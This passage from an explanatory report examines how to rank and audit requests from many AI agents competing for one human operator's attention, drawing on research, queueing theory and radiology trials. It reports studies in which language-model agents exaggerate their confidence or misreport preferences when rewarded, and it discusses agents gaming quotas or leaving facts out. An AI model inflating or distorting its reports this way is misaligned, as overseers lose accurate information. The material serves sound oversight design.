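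Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models exaggerate their confidence when doing so is rewarded, in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. Six agents each had a candidate answer to a web search, and a coordinator chose the two with the highest stated confidence. The researchers fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same model to state its confidence again under different payoffs. When the payoff depended only on selection, stated confidence rose by 22 percentage points compared with a neutral repeat of the question. Of the agents eligible to cross the selection cut-off, 95.8% did so.

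The instructions described the payoffs, so the experiment shows that models respond to an incentive they know about, not that an ordinary coding agent schemes for attention. Even when the models were asked again without an incentive, their confidence differed from their initial answer by an average of 18.5 points.

How honestly agents report their preferences depends on the rules as well as the model. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had agents state preferences to systems that match participants with each other. Agents mostly told the truth under two systems that give no advantage to lying. They misreported more under two others where lying can help, and some got a better match while leaving others worse off, although lying often backfired under one of these systems.

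An organisation can run a similar comparison on its own agents by asking them to rate the urgency of the same requests twice, and telling them in only one round that their answers decide who gets help. The average difference between the two rounds measures exaggeration. Any error in the round where agents weren't told this comes from ignorance or poor calibration, which calls for better information instead of penalties.

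### A shared scale and a central scorer

The simplest remedy is to give all agents the same scale, with an example at each level. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) uses such a scale for three specialist agents that share control of a robot. A bid of 0.2 means the agent's action "barely helps here", while 0.8 means the robot can't progress without it.

That wording suits agents working on the same robot. Two agents with separate tasks could both truthfully report that they are stuck, one on a chart and the other on a live checkout. A scale for an operator should therefore describe consequences and require evidence:

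| Level | Meaning | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Harm is growing now | An open alert from a monitoring system | A checkout charges the wrong price |
| 3 | A deadline falls today | A calendar entry | A sales report goes to a director at noon |
| 2 | The agent has stopped | Its activity log | A code change needs a choice between two designs |
| 1 | The agent can carry on | None | A chart needs colours |

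Software should enforce the urgency scale, for example by rejecting a level 3 request without a calendar entry. *Relic* compared ways of passing a team's working rules to new agents. The agents' software met 25.4% of the behavioural requirements without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could read the rules, and 41.2% when code also enforced them. Those rules governed software development, so the gain for an urgency scale could be different.

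A scale helps agents that don't know what "urgent" means to the operator, but an agent that gains by exaggerating will still choose the highest level it can get away with. A central scorer leaves less room for exaggeration. Each agent supplies facts, such as the deadline and the number of customers affected, and one program uses the same formula to calculate the delay cost and the value of review for every request.

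The scorer still depends on what the agents choose to mention. An agent can leave out that it has other work to do, so the program should take facts from calendars, logs and accounts where it can. Foster points out that agents interpret content from other agents with the same machinery they use for instructions. A scorer that is a language model could therefore treat a forcefully worded request as an instruction, so fixed fields for dates and amounts are safer than free text.

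### Quotas and charges

A quota of, say, three urgent requests a day gives each agent a reason to save them for what matters most to its task. But an agent with nothing important to do can still use all three, and one that hits a serious fault may need eight. Agents that can start other agents could also multiply their allowance, so the quota should be shared across the whole project.

A charge is more flexible, because an agent can ask as often as it likes if it pays for the operator's time. A flat charge based on the price of attention discourages trivial requests, but it doesn't stop an agent from jumping the queue once it has paid. For that, the charge has to reflect the delay imposed on others, an idea that the economist Edward Clarke developed in 1971. In the example with four requests, the agent whose delay cost is really $1 a minute would face these choices:

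| Place in the queue | Cost of its own delay | Charge for delaying others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | $90 | $100 |
| Second | $20 | $30 | $50 |
| Third | $30 | $10 | $40 |
| Last | $40 | $0 | $40 |

The agent now does best in third or last place, where it belongs. The two places are equally good for it because the other request in that part of the queue is just as urgent.

Experiments on email give some evidence of how people respond to a price on attention. Sunder, Cronin and colleagues (2002), in *Markets for Attention*, ran two laboratory experiments in which senders paid postage. Senders became more selective and sent fewer messages, but recipients didn't treat the postage as a sign of importance. Ascher (2008), in *synthetic economy to tackle email overload*, quotes a later study in which workers at a large company attached a virtual currency to their messages, and the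 amount made a statistically significant difference to how quickly recipients opened them. Perhaps the results differ because colleagues who write to each other regularly can learn what a payment means, unlike strangers in a laboratory.

For an operator's queue, the result about senders is more useful, because software can sort requests by payment even if the operator ignores the payments. But agents don't have their own money, so a charge affects them only if it counts in their training or evaluation, or if the designer states it in their instructions and they take it into account. In earlier experiments, stating the costs barely changed one model's choices unless it also reasoned at length. Billing the team that owns the agents may work better, since people can then change the agents that waste the operator's time.

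If the charge for asking a question is too high, agents will guess when they should ask. Suppose an agent's guess has a 20% chance of causing a $500 error, and a correct answer would take $20 of the operator's time. The agent should ask, because guessing costs $100 on average. If its evaluation deducts $150 for every question, it will guess instead, which shortens the queue but costs the organisation $80 more on average than asking.

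Returning the charge for useful requests reduces this problem. *Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam* (Joseph and Thevaranjan, 2008) describes ordinary email postage as essentially a tax and compares it with a system of bonded senders. In an operator's queue, an agent could put up a $20 bond and lose it only if the operator found the request a waste of time. If an answer is worth $5 to the agent's own task, the agent gains on average by asking only when the chance of a refund is above 75%. This works only if the operator judges each request, and a busy operator may just return every bond.

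### Bids for the operator's help

Agents can also bid for help. Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, designed a system in which each robot calculates:

bid = expected result if the human acts now − expected result if the robot acts now

The human helps the robot with the highest bid, if that bid is above zero, and the others continue alone. The robots don't know in advance how good the human is at each kind of task, so they learn from every attempt and share what they learn. Because what one robot learns can help the others, the calculation also adds a bonus for actions that reduce uncertainty about the human.

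In a simulation with four robots crossing a city, the average reward was −132 with bidding and −200 with the Whittle index method of Dahiya and colleagues. (Rewards were negative because every step carried a penalty.) Bidding also did better in a more varied version with two to eight robots. However, the index method takes the human's success rates as given, and the experimenters drew those rates at random. The results are therefore stronger evidence for learning about the operator than for using bids instead of other scores.

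Bidding also saved computation. In a smaller test with two robots, it matched joint planning for both robots when the credit for learning was neither too low nor too high. Each decision took 10.5 minutes with joint planning and two minutes with bidding, which is still slow when the question itself takes only two minutes. With three robots, joint planning needed about 193 minutes per decision.

The winning robot pays nothing. This works because all the robots cooperate, use the same program and measure rewards in the same units. If one of them doubled its bids, it would get more help. When agents serve different owners, a standard remedy is to charge the winner the second-highest bid. If help is worth $50 to one agent and $30 to another, the first pays $30 whether it bids $50 or $90, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. If the second exaggerated enough to win, it would pay $50 for help worth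 $30 to it.

### Scoring stated probabilities against what happened

If agents report how likely their default action is to be wrong, a designer can score those reports later. Let r be the reported probability, and let the outcome be 1 if the default was wrong and 0 if it was right. A squared penalty is the square of the difference between r and the outcome. An agent that believes the probability is 0.2 then expects:

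expected penalty = 0.2 × (1 − r)² + 0.8 × r² = (r − 0.2)² + 0.16

The first term on the right is zero when r is 0.2 and positive otherwise, so an honest report has the lowest expected penalty. A penalty equal to the plain difference doesn't have this property.

| Reported probability | Expected squared penalty | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
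| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

With the plain difference, the agent would do best to report 0 and hide the risk completely.

Neither penalty works unless somebody finds out whether the default was wrong. If the operator checks only decisions with high reported risks, an agent can avoid being scored by always reporting a low one. Random audits prevent this because the agent can't influence which decisions the operator checks. If the operator audits one decision in ten, the designer can multiply each audited penalty by ten to keep the average the same, but the scores then depend much more on luck. Zhou and colleagues found that auditing at this rate made payments under their scoring system 15 times as variable in one set of tasks and 30 times in another.

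A squared penalty also fails near a cut-off. Suppose the operator sees any decision with a reported risk of at least 0.25. An agent that believes the risk is 0.2 can get help by adding 0.05 to its report, which raises its expected penalty by 0.0025. If help is worth 0.10 on the same scale, the agent gains by exaggerating unless the designer multiplies the penalty by 40. For an agent that believes the risk is 0.24, the multiplier would have to be 1,000. Zhou and colleagues prove that no fixed multiplier is enough for every case. In their experiment, a squared penalty reduced the average exaggeration from 22 points to 7, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cut-off.

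They propose deducting whatever an agent gains from being selected. A fuller version also credits the agent for verified results and penalizes it for displacing others. They tested both with a tool that showed each agent the expected payoff of every report it could make. With the squared penalty alone, 75.3% of eligible agents crossed the cut-off. Deducting the gain reduced this to 2.1%, and the fuller version reduced it to 0.8%. However, the simpler version selected exactly the same agents as honest reporting would have in 92.5% of cases, compared with 85.5% for the fuller version.

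The designer has to know what selection is worth to each agent. In simulations, a 5% error in that value reduced the share of correct selections to 46.5% for the fuller version and about 15% for the simpler one. Few organisations could estimate it that closely. It may be easier to judge agents on the combined result of all the tasks, which removes most of what an agent gains by taking help that another needs more.

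### Layers of triage agents

With many agents, a triage agent can answer or reject requests before they reach the operator. The economist Luis Garicano explained in 2000 why firms have such layers. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rarer, harder ones to specialists, who are too expensive to consult about everything. Teaching a worker to solve a problem is worthwhile if the problem comes up often enough to justify the time spent teaching.

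The same calculation applies to a rule the operator writes for agents. If writing the rule takes 20 minutes and answering each question it would settle takes two, the operator recovers the time after ten questions. A question that comes up once a year should go to the operator.

Garicano's theory assumes that workers recognise the problems they can't solve. Overconfident agents often don't, so they will settle some of those problems wrongly instead of passing them on. The theory also sorts problems by how common and difficult they are, whereas an operator has to consider the stakes. A routine-looking payment may belong with the operator because nobody can recover the money.

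Each layer can also lose serious cases. If two layers each pass on 90% of the serious cases they receive, only 81% reach the operator. More get through if the second layer also sees what the first rejected and can send it up. Suppose agents make 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are serious, and each layer flags 90% of serious cases and 10% of harmless ones. If the layers make independent mistakes and every review takes two minutes, the results are:

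| Arrangement | Serious cases that reach the operator | Harmless cases that reach the operator | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 90 | 990 | 36 hours |
| Two layers, both must flag | 81 | 99 | 6 hours |
| Two layers, either can flag | 99 | 1,881 | 66 hours |

Requiring both layers to flag an action saves 30 hours compared with using one layer, but misses nine additional serious cases. That is worthwhile if each missed case costs $200, but far too expensive if each costs $100,000. A designer can combine the arrangements by sending large payments to the operator if either layer flags them, and small ones only if both do. Actions covered by a fixed rule, such as irreversible deletions, should bypass both layers and go directly to the operator.

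Two layers built on the same model are unlikely to make independent mistakes. If they make exactly the same ones, all three arrangements deliver the same 90 serious cases and 990 harmless ones, and the second layer adds only its running costs. Giving the second layer different evidence is probably a better remedy than using a different model, which may share many of the same errors. If the first layer reads the agent's explanation, the second could check payment records or run a test without seeing the explanation.

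### Merging duplicates without hiding disagreement

A triage agent can also merge requests that need the same decision. If four agents ask which time zone to use, answering one merged question might take the operator three minutes instead of eight. The triage agent should list every affected task and the earliest deadline in the merged request, and count a shared delay only once.

A summary of the agents' proposals also has to preserve disagreement. Suppose three agents propose London time and the fourth proposes New York time because the accounts for its report close there. A summary that gives only the majority's choice would omit where the accounts close, which is the fact the operator needs. The agents' reasons are more informative than the number of agents on each side.

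The triage agent should collect each proposal before the agents see each other's, because discussion can make their confidence more accurate on average but less useful for choosing between them. When Zhou and colleagues had agents revise their confidence together, the average squared error of that confidence fell from 0.414 to 0.198. But the resulting selection ranked the documents less well, scoring 0.364 instead of 0.453 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

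The operator may also need to give more than one answer. In the time zone example, three reports could use London time and the fourth New York time. If the triage agent sends "London time" to all four agents, the fourth will produce a wrong report with the operator's apparent approval.

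## Testing whether the ranking works

Operators correct only the decisions they see, so a ranking looks no worse when it leaves out a serious mistake. To find out whether the ranking works, a designer needs evidence about the decisions it leaves out.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank that learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it makes the loan. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists others from medical testing, hiring, policing, financial auditing and content moderation.

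The problem gets worse if the designer trains the next ranking on these records. Suppose agents make 1,000 payments and the operator opens the 50 with the highest scores. If the designer labels the other 950 as correct because nobody complained, the new ranking will leave out the same kinds of payment.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) shows that this can hide a problem completely. In its example, half of a platform's text posts and 95% of its videos are harmful. The platform's software has data on the text posts but none on the videos. For every unfamiliar type of post, it assumes that a review could be as useful as the data allow, which is a common way to make a program explore.

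In one content moderation example, a text stays online 96 times as long as a video, so reviewing a text prevents more harm, and the queue of texts is always longer. Reviewers take the next post from the longer queue, and with high probability they never see a video. Since the software has no evidence against videos, it leaves them all online, though a few reviews would have shown that it should remove them. The value of a review therefore includes the information it provides for later decisions of the same kind, which a score for the current decision alone leaves out.

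A designer can try to correct the records afterwards for kinds of decision that operators seldom open. If operators open one in ten decisions of some kind, each of those can count as ten. But no multiplier helps with a kind they never open. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for biased samples often fail in this situation, even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew.

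To get exact estimates, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that every kind of case has some chance of selection, and that selection among cases with the same recorded details doesn't depend on how they would turn out. Records are usually incomplete, so the second assumption can fail. For example, an operator might open a payment because they remember the supplier from an old dispute that isn't in the records.

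Comparing operators can reveal some of what each one misses. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a case one person would leave unexamined might have gone to someone who would have examined it. If requests are assigned more or less at random, and one operator examines small payments while another ignores them, the first operator's findings show roughly what the second is missing. The comparison provides no evidence about decisions that both ignore.

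### A random audit

The most direct test is a random audit, in which a person checks a random sample of the decisions the ranking did not show. Say the ranking left out 1,000 decisions last week. Software picks 100 of them at random, the operator checks them, and two turn out to be serious mistakes. This suggests that about 20 of the 1,000 were serious mistakes.

That estimate is rough, because a sample of 100 could easily contain two serious mistakes by chance when the real total is much lower or higher. The 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 70. If the operator had found none, the other 900 decisions could still contain serious mistakes. The upper limit would be about 30, because a random sample of 100 would miss all 30 only about 4% of the time.

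The audit also gives an estimate of the share of serious mistakes that the ranking shows to the operator. If the operator found 30 serious mistakes among the decisions shown, the ranking caught 30 of an estimated 50, or 60%. With the interval above, the true share could be from 30% to 94%. After ten similar weeks, with 1,000 checks and 20 serious mistakes found, the range would narrow to about 50% to 70%. At two minutes a check, the audit takes three hours and 20 minutes a week, which has to come out of the operator's attention budget.

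Several details affect what the result means:

- The sample should come from the agents' activity logs, so that it includes decisions that no agent asked about.
- The person checking misses some mistakes too. If they catch 80%, an estimate of 20 means that there were really about 25.
- The operator will probably read more carefully if the software marks a decision as an audit. Mixing audits into the ordinary queue avoids this.
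- Some mistakes take weeks to show. The software should keep a list of audited decisions and look up their outcomes later.

### Checking riskier groups more often

An ordinary random sample spends most of its checks on harmless decisions. The designer can instead divide the decisions into groups, check the riskier group more heavily, and weight the results to make up for it. Here the operator again checks 100 decisions out of 1,000:

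| Group | Decisions not shown | Checked | Each check stands for | Serious mistakes found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier | 200 | 50 | 4 decisions | 4 | 16 |
| Safer | 800 | 50 | 16 decisions | 0 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is 16 mistakes. Without the weights, the estimate from four mistakes in 100 checks would be 40, because risky decisions make up a far larger share of the sample than of the agents' work.

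Shifting too many checks to the riskier group can make the estimate less precise. If the riskier group contained 15 serious mistakes and the safer group five, the standard error of the estimate would be about 13 with an ordinary random sample and 11 with this split. With 80 checks in the riskier group and 20 in the safer one, it would rise to about 15. Each mistake found in the safer group would then add 40 to the estimate, so the result would depend heavily on whether the sample happened to include one.

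Grouping decisions by their ranking scores is convenient, but the designer must give every group some chance of being checked, however safe it looks. Otherwise, errors in the unchecked groups will again go unnoticed.

### Learning when reviews are scarce and slow

A random audit is a slow way to learn about a rare kind of decision. If videos made up one post in 500, about 82% of random samples of 100 posts would contain no videos.

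Content moderators face this problem on a large scale. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. They describe a common practice in which software removes posts above one harm score, keeps those below another and sends the rest to reviewers. These cut-offs stay the same when posts surge or reviewers are away, and they treat two types of post with the same average harm alike, even if the harm varies much more in one type.

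Lykouris and Weng propose comparing the harm a review could prevent with the number of similar posts already waiting. The system sends a post for review if:

weight × expected harm per hour × hours online ≥ posts of the same type already waiting

The expected harm is the harm that remains after the software makes its best guess about whether to keep or remove the post. If a text post causes an expected harm of 0.5 an hour for 96 hours, and the weight is 0.1, its score is 0.1 × 0.5 × 96 = 4.8, so the system accepts texts until five are waiting. A video that stays online for one hour, with an expected harm of 0.05, scores 0.005, so the system accepts it only when no other video is waiting. When reviewers fall behind, the queue grows and a post needs a higher score to be accepted.

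To avoid ignoring unfamiliar types of post, the system also has a queue for learning, which holds at most one post at a time. The system can place a new post there when the data don't clearly show whether posts of that type are usually harmful. Reviewers deal with this queue first. Lykouris and Weng prove that the number of posts passing through it grows only with the logarithm of time, so learning takes up a shrinking share of the reviewers' work.

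The limit of one matters because the system learns nothing from a post until somebody has reviewed it, and every post it sends for review lengthens the wait for the others. Sending a hundred videos at once would delay the first few labels, which might have made reviewing the rest unnecessary.

An operator's queue could work the same way. When an agent starts using a new payment service, the software could put one of its payments at the front of the queue and wait for the result of the review before deciding whether to send another. This wouldn't replace random audits, because the method learns only about types of decision that the designer has defined. Lykouris and Weng's evidence consists of proofs and simulations in which a review always reveals the truth, but a real operator who approved a bad payment would teach the system that such payments are safe.

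### What to measure

Each of the obvious measures of success leaves something out, so a designer needs several.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided per hour of attention | Losses that corrections prevented, minus harm from wrong corrections, divided by the operator's hours | Losses that nobody prevented |
| Share of serious cases shown | Serious cases shown within the attention budget, divided by all serious cases as estimated by audit | Whether the operator saw them in time and recognised them |
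| Longest wait | Time from request to answer for the slowest request | How long the other requests waited |
| Share of requests that changed the outcome | Requests after which the agent did something different from its default action, divided by all requests | Whether the change was an improvement |
| Accuracy on planted cases | Planted mistakes caught, divided by those planted | Mistakes unlike the planted ones |

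Loss avoided per hour can reward doing very little, as can the return on human effort in robot fleets. The figure for the longest wait should include requests that an agent withdrew or settled by default. Otherwise, the software could improve it by giving up on old requests.

Planted cases are most useful if the designer inserts them before the ranking scores them, because planting them directly in the operator's queue would test only the operator. If the designer plants 50 mistakes, the ranking shows the operator 40 and the operator catches 30, then the ranking finds 80%, the operator catches 75% of those, and together they catch 60%. The software must be able to stop a planted payment or deletion before it happens. Planting a few cases a week is safer than planting many, since people find dangerous items more easily when they are common, which would inflate the operator's catch rate.

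Approval rates and request counts are the easiest numbers to collect, but they are weak evidence of whether the ranking works. The two rankings below order the same 1,000 decisions, 20 of which are serious mistakes. The operator refuses only decisions that are seriously wrong.

| | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 50 |
| Approval rate | 90% | 90% |
| Serious mistakes stopped | 10 | 5 |
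| Serious mistakes that get through | 10 | 15 |

A new ranking can appear on a dashboard to have halved interruptions with no loss of quality, even when it hasn't. A high approval rate can mean that the agents are good, that the ranking picks harmless decisions, or that the operator has stopped reading. The number of requests also falls when agents guess instead of asking, or when they put several questions into one message.

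### From old logs to a live trial

A new ranking can harm real work, so it makes sense to test it in stages, with each stage showing what the previous one couldn't.

In the first stage, the designer scores last quarter's logged decisions with the new ranking and checks whether it would have shown the operator the ones that later caused trouble, much as Meta tested its risk score on old incidents. This takes a few hours and exposes no one to harm. But unless the logs include random audits, they miss the same kinds of problems the old ranking missed. The designer also can't tell from them what an agent would have done after a different answer, or how long the operator would have spent on a different queue.

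In the second stage, the new ranking runs on live decisions while the old one still controls the queue. Suppose each picks 50 of 1,000 decisions, with 35 in common. The operator already sees the old ranking's 50, so comparing the two just requires checking the 15 that only the new one picked. To estimate how many serious mistakes both rankings miss, the operator also has to audit a sample of the 935 decisions that neither picked. If six of the new ranking's 15 turn out to be serious mistakes, compared with two of the old one's 15, the result is promising, but the sample is small.

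The third stage assigns the two rankings at random, because silent running can't show how the operator will behave once the new ranking controls the queue. It is better to randomise whole days, or separate operators and their agents, than individual requests that share one operator. If half of those requests jump the queue, the other half wait longer, and the comparison exaggerates the benefit. If unfinished work carries over from one day to the next, the designer can use longer blocks or exclude the first hours of each block from the comparison.

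Randomising by day makes a trial slow. Say the loss from mistakes and delays varies from day to day with a standard deviation of $500, and the designer hopes to save $250 a day. By a standard rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting that saving requires:

16 × (500 ÷ 250)² = 64 days with each ranking

That is about six months of working days for one operator, regardless of how many requests arrive. Several operators can finish sooner. The fixed rules for irreversible actions should apply under both rankings throughout.

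### What simulations of X-ray lists show

Radiologists have more experience with AI-ranked queues than almost anyone. By late 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 87 programs that examine medical images and flag urgent ones. Radiologists then read the flagged images first, instead of reading all images in order of arrival.

*Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated a worklist of chest X-rays using data from a German university hospital. The timing of arrivals and reports came from 1,408 examinations, and the frequency of eight findings came from 600 X-rays. The simulation covered 11,000 days and about a million X-rays, which an AI program sorted by the most urgent finding it detected in each. In one version, any X-ray that had waited longer than a fixed limit moved to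 the front.

The table shows the average and longest times, in minutes, until the report was ready. A pneumothorax (collapsed lung) was the most urgent finding. A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.

| Order of reading | Pneumothorax | Pleural effusion | Normal X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 / 890 | 81 / 932 | 80 / 940 |
| AI ranking | 36 / 1,178 | 55 / 2,144 | 114 / 2,093 |
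| AI ranking with a waiting limit | 39 / 979 | 53 / 1,357 | 114 / 1,412 |
| Perfect ranking | 30 / 320 | 45 / 1,016 | 132 / 2,087 |

The AI ranking cut the average wait for patients with a collapsed lung by more than half, but the longest wait grew by almost five hours. The program missed 18% of collapsed lungs, and a missed one could end up behind every flagged X-ray. A more sensitive setting missed only 5%, but it flagged so many healthy patients that the longest wait for a collapsed lung rose to 1,293 minutes.

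The waiting limit removed much of this harm and only slightly raised the average time. For every finding, though, the longest time was still higher than with reading in order of arrival, so Baltruschat and colleagues overstate their results when they write that the limit solves the problem. The longest time is a single extreme case out of tens of thousands, so a designer should also look at the slowest 1%.

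The benefit of a ranking depends heavily on how busy the reader is. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, used queueing theory to analyse this at the FDA. In their basic case, one radiologist needs ten minutes per image on average, 10% of patients have the disease, and the program catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 11% of the others. The radiologist drops an unflagged image as soon as a flagged one arrives. Working through the formulas gives these average waits:

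| Utilisation | Order of arrival | With AI, patients who have the disease | With AI, patients whose disease it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| 50% | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 4 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes | 8 minutes | 111 minutes |

At 80% utilisation, the program saves patients with the disease 36 minutes on average. The paper's text gives a figure of about an hour, which can't be right because there were only 40 minutes to save. Ranking makes almost no difference when the queue is quiet, so an organisation that tests a ranking on an operator with plenty of spare time may conclude that it is useless. A test in an unusually busy week could make the ranking look better than it will be later.

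Putting some patients first makes others wait. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extended the FDA model to several diseases. In one simulation, a program looked for blocked arteries in the brain, while other patients on the same list had bleeding around the brain that no program looked for. At 80% utilisation and the program's best setting, patients with bleeding waited up to about 15 minutes longer, which rose to about 50 minutes when the program raised more false alarms. The average time saved per patient with a blocked artery always exceeded the average delay per patient with bleeding, but there were more patients with bleeding.

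Something similar could happen with agents if the score reliably gives high priority to dangerous deletions but not to dangerous emails. Each new deletion alert would push the emails further back in the queue. A designer should therefore separately measure the waits for serious cases that the score wasn't built to find.

### What happened in hospitals

Studies in working hospitals are harder to interpret because they often change more than the reading order. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays, first in order of arrival and then, after a four-week break, with an AI ranking. The mean time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82.

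The second session also came with a tool that drafted the reports, which cut the median time spent on each X-ray from two minutes to 32 seconds. Mean times for normal X-rays fell by 89%, although a ranking alone should have made those wait longer, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the ranking. The effect of the ranking is easier to see within the second session, where the median critical X-ray was ready after 19 minutes and the median normal one after 64 minutes. In the first session, urgency made no significant difference.

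Comparing flagged with unflagged cases can also mislead because part of the gap in waiting times can come from unflagged cases waiting longer than they did before flagging began. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* examined a program that flags bleeding on head scans. Radiologists opened flagged outpatient scans after 70 minutes on average and unflagged ones after 674. In the emergency department, there was no significant difference, probably because the median wait there was only about 15 minutes.

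How the software presents its ranking also matters. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a review of 38 studies by Momin and colleagues, in which programs that reordered the list cut turnaround times by 43.7%, while those that only displayed a notice cut them by 7.6%. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes a study in which the radiologists didn't know that software had reordered their list. The median time to report a flagged routine scan still fell from 512 minutes to 19, so the order alone can greatly affect speed.

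Faster reports don't necessarily help patients. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this in LungIMPACT, a trial at five English hospital trusts covering 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors. The trial switched AI prioritisation on or off at random each day. According to its entry in the ISRCTN register of clinical studies, radiologists still had the AI's findings when they reviewed an X-ray on days when prioritisation was off. The trial therefore tested the effect of reading order separately from the help that AI gives with reading.

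| Median time from X-ray | Without AI prioritisation | With AI prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |

Reports came 13 hours sooner, but patients did not get a scan, diagnosis or treatment significantly sooner. With 558 cancers, the trial can't rule out a small effect in either direction. Its estimate for the time to diagnosis ranges from 17% shorter to 16% longer. Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals lacked the capacity to report immediately and to arrange the next tests. In an earlier study by members of the same team, staff read X-rays at once and sent patients for a scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

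If ranking an operator's queue gets an agent its answer two hours sooner but the release still happens on Friday, the people waiting for the release have gained nothing. A trial should therefore measure both how quickly the operator answers and when the finished work reaches the people who need it.

In LungIMPACT, the AI and the radiologist disagreed on 28,261 X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and recommended some action in 4,994 (19%) of the ones they reviewed. The paper's summary gives this number as 6,750, which matches the data only if it includes the 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.

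A review of disagreements can't find mistakes that both sides make. The radiologist and the AI both called the X-ray normal for 33 of the 558 people with cancer. Those 33 people were diagnosed after a median of 177 days, compared with 38 days for people whose X-rays both had called abnormal. Some of the 33 cancers may not have been visible yet, but only a random check of the X-rays on which both agreed could have shown how many were visible.

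### Where agents differ from X-rays

Audits matter more for agents than for hospitals, because fewer of an agent's mistakes are discovered without one. Patients with a missed cancer usually become ill and return, so hospitals eventually learn about many of their mistakes, but if an agent puts a wrong figure in a report, perhaps nobody will ever notice.

The ranking also doesn't affect how many people have a collapsed lung, whereas agents react to the answers they get. An agent that gets quick answers finishes sooner and starts work that raises new questions, and one that gains from urgent wording may use more of it. Replaying old logs misses both effects, which is a good reason to run a live trial afterwards.

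Agents also change quickly. LungIMPACT collected X-rays for 17 months, and few teams will keep the same model for that long. The audit that found two serious mistakes in 100 decisions covered only one week, and a single bad instruction may have caused both. After an update, the designer has to start a new audit. Updates are less of a problem for a randomised trial, because a new model that arrives halfway through affects days under both rankings.

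Agents are easier to study than patients in one respect, because a designer can copy an agent's task into an isolated environment and run it twice, once with the operator's answer and once with the default action. The difference between the results estimates how much the answer helped, and repeating both runs several times shows how much of the difference is due to chance. This works for a code change that automated tests can check, but much less well for an email to a customer, because the isolated environment has no real customer to reply.
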